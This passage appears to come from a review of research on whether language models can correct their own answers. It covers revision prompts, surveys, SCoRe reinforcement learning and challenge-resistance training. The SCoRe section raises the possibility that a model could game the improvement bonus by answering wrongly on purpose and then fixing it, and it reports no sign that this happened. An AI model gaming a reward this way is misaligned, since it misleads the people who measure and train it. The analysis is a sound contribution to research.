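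The classifier doesn't always find such clues. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, replacing every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but with the classifier it stayed at 56.1%. Zhang calls the classifier results exploratory because the records don't show for every model that the training and test questions were separate. The classifier also learns from labelled answers, so a gain from it is not purely intrinsic.

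The wording of a revision request also affects accuracy. Zhang tested five revision instructions on 11 models with the same first answers to BoolQ. All five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request for a quick check lowered it the least, while stronger encouragement to switch changed more correct answers to wrong ones than it fixed.

Almost all new systems for revising answers use an outside signal, such as running code, retrieving documents or calling a solver, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers. The survey also found that papers on intrinsic self-correction, in which the model relies only on its own judgement, had become rare. The word "self" can obscure this change. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026), for example, defines self-improvement to allow separate verifiers and teacher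 models, provided the process is automatic.

Another survey, *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), points out that a model's own feedback cannot supply a fact the model never learned. Reflexion's agent could learn where the lamp was by observing the room, but not by rereading its first plan.

### Training a model to correct itself

A model that revises badly can learn to revise better. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, started with Gemini 1.5 Flash, which solved 52.6% of a set of competition maths problems at the first attempt and 41.4% after revising its answers.

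Training on examples of revision did not work well. When the examples contained only successful repairs, the model changed even more right answers to wrong ones than before. With added examples in which the first and revised answers were both right, one version made so few changes that revision had no effect on accuracy, which stayed at 55.0%. The mistakes in the training examples also came from an earlier version of the model, and the model could learn to fix those without learning to fix its new ones.

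Their method, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. The first stage rewards a correct second answer while keeping the first answers close to those of the original model. This stops the model from simply learning to write one good answer and repeat it. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for improvement. If r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

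r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

apart from a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. With α = 2, two right answers earn 2 points, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 3, and a right answer followed by a wrong one loses 1. A model could in principle profit by making a deliberate mistake and then fixing it. There is no sign that this happened, since first-attempt accuracy was 60.0% both with the bonus and without it.

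After training, revision raised the model's accuracy from 60.0% to 64.4%. The model had learned mostly to leave right answers alone. It spoiled only 2% of them when revising, down from 30% before training, while the share of wrong answers it corrected rose only from about 10% to 14.5%. If it had still corrected only about 10%, revision would have raised accuracy to about 62.5%. The two correction rates are not strictly comparable, because the trained model's remaining errors were probably on harder problems.

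Kumar and colleagues also compared revision with independent sampling at equal compute, which earlier work had not done. With 32 solutions per problem, a majority vote over independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points. Generating 16 answers, revising each once and then voting raised it by 10.5 points.

*ReCrit* (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B with a method that accounted for how its answers changed after a critic's feedback. This raised its average final accuracy from 38.2% to 51.5%, compared with 40.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) trained agents on an expert model's written criticisms of their attempts. These agents did better than agents trained only on the corrected actions.

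In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) had a model answer a question, argue against its own answer in a separate context, and then rule on the argument before giving a final answer. An answer key determined the rewards for the two answers and the ruling. They then tested whether the model could withstand objections from 17 challengers, most of them other models.

| Qwen3-8B | Before training | After training |
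|---|---|---|
| Kept its right answer against a wrong challenge | 53.3% | 88.9% |
| Corrected its wrong answer after a right challenge | 84.1% | 53.3% |

### Whether the skill was there before training

Abbasloo and Cheng conclude that training created this skill rather than eliciting it. Asking the untrained Qwen3-8B to reflect on its answer raised its average accuracy on nine benchmarks only from 50.0% to 50.1%. Neither training for correct first answers nor their own version of SCoRe made the model better at handling challenges.

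However, their figures support a more mixed conclusion. The trained model resisted both wrong and right challenges more often, so part of the change was a general reluctance to switch. An odds ratio can separate this reluctance from the ability to tell right challenges from wrong ones. It compares the odds of keeping a right answer with the odds of keeping a wrong one, so a model without that ability would score 1. Qwen3-8B scored 6.0 before training and 9.1 afterwards, so it already had the ability to some extent before training.

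Training made Gemma-2 9B less likely to switch from its first answers, and also better at choosing which ones to keep. Abbasloo and Cheng biased the untrained model towards its first answers until it switched as rarely as the trained version. It still scored 7.5 points lower than the trained version against one outside challenger and 4.4 points lower against another.

The same uncertainty applies to SCoRe. Kumar and colleagues argue that models often have the knowledge to answer a question but fail to use it. Before training, the Gemini model corrected about one in ten of its wrong answers, but its overall score fell 11 points when it had to decide for itself what to change. Training changed its weights and used an answer key to identify which revisions were improvements, so the trained model's success can't show that the original model could already judge when to revise. *Self-Distillation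 Zero* (2026) similarly describes its starting models as good at writing answers but poor at revising them until they were trained to revise.

A fairer test of the untrained Gemini model would leave its weights alone and change only how readily it switches answers, as Abbasloo and Cheng did with Gemma-2 9B. If a single setting, chosen on separate problems, turned the model's 11-point loss in the SCoRe paper into a gain, that would be good evidence that it could already recognise many of its errors. Kumar and colleagues did not run this test.
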